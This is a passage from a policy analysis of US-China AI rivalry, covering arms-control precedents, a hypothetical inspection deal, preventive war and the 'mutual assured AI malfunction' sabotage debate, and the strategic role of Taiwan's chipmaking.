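| 1963 | The United States was far ahead in long-range weapons | A hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests |
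| 1964 | The United States was still far ahead | No freeze on missiles |
| 1969–1972 | The two were roughly equal in land-based missiles | Limits on missile launchers and missile defences |

When the Nixon-era talks opened in November 1969, the Soviet Union had about as many land-based long-range missiles as the United States (1,054), but it was still behind in bombers and submarine missiles. This history suggests that a weaker power will accept hotlines and narrow bans but resist caps on its main weapons until it has caught up.

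However, Coe and Vaynman credit satellite surveillance rather than parity. Both conditions changed in the same few years, so this case alone can't show how much each contributed.

A weaker power will sometimes sign an unequal cap, as Japan did in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. Japan accepted a limit on battleship tonnage that was 60% of the American one and kept to the treaty for more than a decade. A country that expects to fall further behind may prefer a fixed gap to a growing one. China could reason the same way, but only if it believed that the limits would constrain the United States.

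### A deal in which China inspects the United States

A large lead might produce an agreement that mainly restrains the leader. In a hypothetical story by Scher and Thiergart, an American company builds AI that can do almost all remote work while the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that the system will soon produce something far more powerful, and threatens war if development continues. The two governments then agree to let China check that American development is moving slowly. Most inspections take place in the United States because China has few chips. In return for its restraint, China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

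Such a deal is easy to find in the earlier example. If both countries expect 80–20 from a race, the United States could slow down and transfer benefits worth 20 to China, and each would be 15 better off than if they raced. But in the story, China's threat leads Washington to negotiate, whereas Anthropic expects American strength to lead Beijing to do so.

The practical difficulties fall mostly on the United States. Chinese inspectors would see inside the world's leading AI projects, while Washington would learn much less about China. Beijing would also want benefits that Washington could not cancel. Online access to a model can end overnight, as it did in June 2026. A copy of the weights would be a more credible offer because Washington could not take it back, but it would shrink the American lead.

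Controls do help with the monitoring part of this plan. Scher and Thiergart point out that AI chips are easier to monitor when they are kept in fewer countries, because fewer governments have to take part. This advantage would fade as Chinese factories produced more chips, and inspections would then have to cover both countries more equally.

### When buying time could lead to a treaty

An American lead is most likely to produce a treaty if it is long enough for the United States to respond to cheating, but neither government expects it to become permanent domination. The two governments would also need to have similar estimates of the gap and both believe that racing is dangerous even for the winner. Washington would have to specify which limits on Chinese AI would earn which relief from export controls, accept limits on its own AI, and make the offer while Beijing still wanted the technology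 the controls withhold.

Few of these conditions held in early December 2026. Washington had not publicly offered to relax its controls in return for limits on Chinese AI. The most promising sign was shared fear, since alarm over Mythos had revived interest in talks in the spring even though the American lead had not obviously changed. Another such shock could create an opening for a treaty, but the two governments would be more able to use it if they had already agreed on how to measure the lead and check compliance with a limit.

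## Sabotage, Taiwan and preventive war

A country starts a preventive war when it expects to be weaker later and would rather fight now. In 1914, for example, German generals feared that Russia's rearmament, due to finish around 1917, would make a later war unwinnable. Some pressed for an early war. Historians disagree about how much that fear contributed to the First World War. Fearon's commitment problem explains why a rising country cannot easily calm such fears with promises.

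### When fear of AI could lead to an attack

A government would have reason to attack a rival's AI projects only if it believed several things at once. It would have to expect the rival to gain a decisive advantage, doubt that it could catch up or copy the technology, and think that an attack would work. It would also have to consider the risk of war more bearable than domination. Put simply, an attack looks worthwhile if

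q × (1 − r) × s × D > w × C

where q is the chance that the rival reaches a decisive advantage if left alone, r is the chance that the threatened country catches up anyway, and s is the chance that an attack prevents the advantage. D is the loss from being dominated, w is the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war, and C is the loss from such a war.

Suppose, for illustration, that D is 100 and C is 1,000. If q and r are both 50% and s is 40%, the left side is 10, so an attack makes sense only if the chance of nuclear war is below 1%. A more confident government, certain of being dominated and 80% sure that an attack would prevent it, would accept a chance of up to 8%.

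Governments have good reasons to be less confident. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that superintelligence is still theoretical and that leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter, Import AI, that telling leaders how powerful AI may become helps them prepare but may also make a preventive attack more likely.

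Nuclear weapons also make decisive advantage less plausible. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country that cares more about the outcome can hold out. He doubts that AI would change this, partly because a disarming first strike would involve thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse together.

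China would risk less by copying American AI than by going to war over it. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first if it expected to put the technology to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy the research China hoped to learn from.

The Cuban missile crisis is the main counterexample. In 1962 the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, although its defence secretary, Robert McNamara, did not think they changed the overall nuclear balance. Leaders may therefore take great risks over a smaller shift in power than some people expect from AI.

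In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge preventive war unlikely. They think countries would be more likely to start one to preserve their own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. By their analysis, a leading United States might therefore be more likely to attack than China, although the usual fear is that China would attack an American project.

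That conclusion comes from scenarios, since no country has fought a war over AI. The closest historical evidence concerns nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States both do. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, before its first test, but decided against it.

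### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of attack could be a source of stability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would disable a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain unchallengeable power. If every country knows this, none should try to gain such power. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

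The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens a country with sabotage before it finishes an AI project, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. The clearest justification for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement, each generation designing the next.

The proposal assumes that rivals can detect a bid for dominance in time, that an attack would stop it, and that retaliation would stay limited. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the original proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to this and other critiques in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

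### Could a rival see the bid in time?

Chips and data centres are the easiest parts of an AI project to observe, but they may not show how close it is to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that new algorithms and better use of data matter as much as hardware, and points out that DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials. A government could miss a breakthrough or mistake a new cloud service for a bid for dominance. Spying can also be used to steal technology, so a rival might see monitoring as an attempt to win the race.

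False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. If one in 100 large AI projects were a real bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies spotted 90% of those but wrongly flagged 5% of the others, about 85% of their alarms would be false.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. In METR's study of Anthropic, for example, AI was already speeding up the company's research considerably while people still directed it, so full automation might have no obvious starting point. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique, fears that recursive self-improvement could then take only days or weeks.

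Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion taking months to years, which would leave time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Poor visibility, they argue, is a danger of any race to superintelligence, not of MAIM in particular. That is true, but a policy of early sabotage makes each false alarm more dangerous. The power grid comparison is also imperfect, because everyone would notice a blackout, while a recursion might be visible only inside one company.

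### Would sabotage work?

Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's AI projects highly vulnerable because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, conspicuous buildings, most AI companies have lax security, and the supply of chips is fragile. Critics accept some of this but doubt that an attack would do more than delay a determined country. Wildeford and Delaney note that such a country could rebuild its data centres or move the work elsewhere. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

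Even a successful attack might not deter anyone. The victim would mainly lose its project, but a country that obeys the threat gives up its project anyway, so it has little reason to obey. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every attempt. Threats could steer a rival away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection instead of research. If the rival continued anyway, others would have clearer evidence of its intentions.

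MAIM is more stable if each country leaves its AI projects somewhat exposed, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise against defences so strong that a rival might see them as a drastic escalation. But companies need strong defences to stop criminals and foreign spies from stealing model weights. If those defences also happened to make covert sabotage impossible, deterrence would rest on missile threats alone, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable.

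### Would retaliation stay limited?

In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the United States left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging non-nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney argue that this could deter China from sabotage, because Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government scrutinises the other's research and is ready to act on ambiguous signs.

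Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to agree on a series of escalating responses, starting with mild ones, so that each step warns the other side before anything worse happens. They regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total dominance, which they consider the real aggression. They also say MAIM can work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged it.

The last claim fits badly with the ladder. Mild sabotage works as a warning only if the victim knows who did it and why. Otherwise the victim may blame the wrong country. It may also mistake an ordinary technical failure for an attack. With only two leading AI powers, each would probably suspect the other first.

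Mazarr would have the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep their AI capabilities close to each other's, and make their societies harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race. Mazarr's plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so there will be no single moment when a rival must act or submit. The acceleration METR reported makes that assumption less secure, though faster progress can still be uneven.

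### What Taiwan makes

A war between the United States and China is more likely to begin over Taiwan than over a data centre. Beijing claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954 and 1958, about three decades before the chipmaker TSMC existed. A war over Taiwan would now also stop the factories that make most of the chips for American AI.

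Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity to make processors below 10 nanometres in 2022, South Korea had 31% and the United States had practically none, according to 2024 estimates by the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, and Boston Consulting Group. They expected Taiwan's share to fall to 47% by 2032 and the American share to reach 28%.

TSMC has since enlarged its plans for Arizona. *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race* (Hart, 2026), an article on a small news site, puts the investment at $265 billion, for ten chip factories and two packaging plants. Much of the planned capacity does not exist yet. *Rebuilding the American edge* (Cheng, 2026) describes how hard it is to restore expertise that the United States lost long ago. David Feith, a former White House official, also sees permits as an obstacle. *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst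 says* (Fan, 2026) reports that he called Taiwan's role in the AI supply chain irreplaceable for the foreseeable future.

An AI processor is of little use until a plant has joined it to its high-bandwidth memory, in a step called packaging. Hart reports that Nvidia takes about 60% of the capacity for TSMC's main method of doing this. TSMC made its first wafers of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in October 2025, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

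### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan call the chip industry a "silicon shield". The idea is that China would hurt itself by attacking, because its companies also buy Taiwanese chips, and that the United States would have a strong reason to defend the island, which Beijing has to take into account.

China could not avoid the damage by capturing the factories intact, because the factories need foreign machines, parts and engineers to keep running. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, therefore raise the possibility that a Dutch lithography machine could deter the next war over Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* urges Washington to use its dependence on the island to argue for stability, both at home and in Beijing. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns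 that the same dependence could draw the United States into a war it would otherwise stay out of.

It is hard to tell whether Taiwan's chip industry deters China from invading. China has not invaded, but American forces and the difficulty of a landing by sea could also explain that. The case for this "silicon shield" rests mostly on reasoning rather than direct evidence.

American chip controls weaken one of China's reasons not to attack Taiwan, its reliance on chips made by TSMC. TSMC can no longer make leading AI chips for China's largest technology companies, so those companies would lose less if its factories stopped. Beijing's limits on imports of H200 chips, which contain TSMC processors, have the same effect. China still has reasons for restraint, because it buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan and would face sanctions after an attack.

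A war could narrow the gap in chip production. Nvidia produces about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. If the war stopped production in Taiwan, and factories elsewhere could make only 10% of Nvidia's usual output, the ratio would fall to 2.5 to 1. That assumes Chinese factories kept working without foreign parts, which is doubtful. The United States would also keep the chips it already had, so its lead in total computing power would shrink over years rather than weeks.

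### If either side no longer needs Taiwan

Self-sufficiency would affect the two countries' decisions differently.

| | The US still needs Taiwan's chips | The US can get enough chips elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **China still needs them** | Both lose heavily from a war | China loses heavily, but may doubt that Washington would fight |
| **China makes its own** | China could hurt American AI far more than its own | Chips barely affect either side's decision |

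The bottom left combination is the most dangerous, and the dates suggest it could occur. AI Futures Project expects China to make significant amounts of advanced chips in the early 2030s if American controls stay poorly enforced. In the 2024 forecast, Taiwan still has nearly half of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity in 2032. The larger Arizona plans would shorten this overlap if TSMC carries them out, and stricter controls on chipmaking tools would delay it.

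Export controls stop China from buying most of Taiwan's best chips, and China cannot yet replace them. It therefore has less to lose from a war than it would if it could buy them freely, but it still lacks a secure supply of its own.

AI may also affect how a war over Taiwan goes. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on the island, though the United States could make those forces harder to find. Mueller adds that either country might attack the other's AI industry during such a war to weaken or coerce it. Data centres could therefore become targets even if neither government feared superintelligence.

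### The risk of war under each outcome

Comparing the three outcomes means combining these arguments, since the historical evidence concerns nuclear programmes and trade and not AI.

| Outcome | Once it is in place | On the way there |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Neither country can coerce the other by cutting off AI supplies, but a war over Taiwan would cost China less | China expects a complete cut-off while the US still depends on Taiwan |
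| Arms control | Less fear of a sudden advantage, if both trust the checks | Each may rush to get ahead before the limits apply |
| Failed containment | Neither is far behind, but a breakthrough could quickly open a gap | American leaders may see a last chance to keep their lead |

A working agreement probably carries the lowest risk of war, because it directly addresses the fear that a rival will suddenly pull ahead. It would also make threats clearer. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes a strike based on suspicion from a threat to enforce safety standards that both sides have defined. But an agreement that collapsed could leave the two countries worse off than before. Under MIRI's draft, for instance, they would have moved their chips into a limited number of declared sites, and each would know where the other's were.

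If containment failed and China nearly caught up with the United States, much of the motive for preventive war would disappear. The danger would come earlier, if Burdette and Demelash are right that a country is most likely to fight to preserve a monopoly. In December 2026, the United States had no monopoly on AGI to defend, and Chinese models were only months behind. A long American lead followed by a sudden Chinese advance would be more dangerous than the gradual narrowing that most measurements showed before November.

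A completed split falls between the two. It ends disputes over chip supplies but does nothing to limit what either country builds. Getting there looks like the most dangerous of the three transitions, because China's restraint over Taiwan could weaken years before the United States has enough factories elsewhere. It could also take the longest. Leaders can sign an agreement within months, and a lead in models can disappear in a year, but replacing Taiwan's factories will take both countries well into the 2030s.
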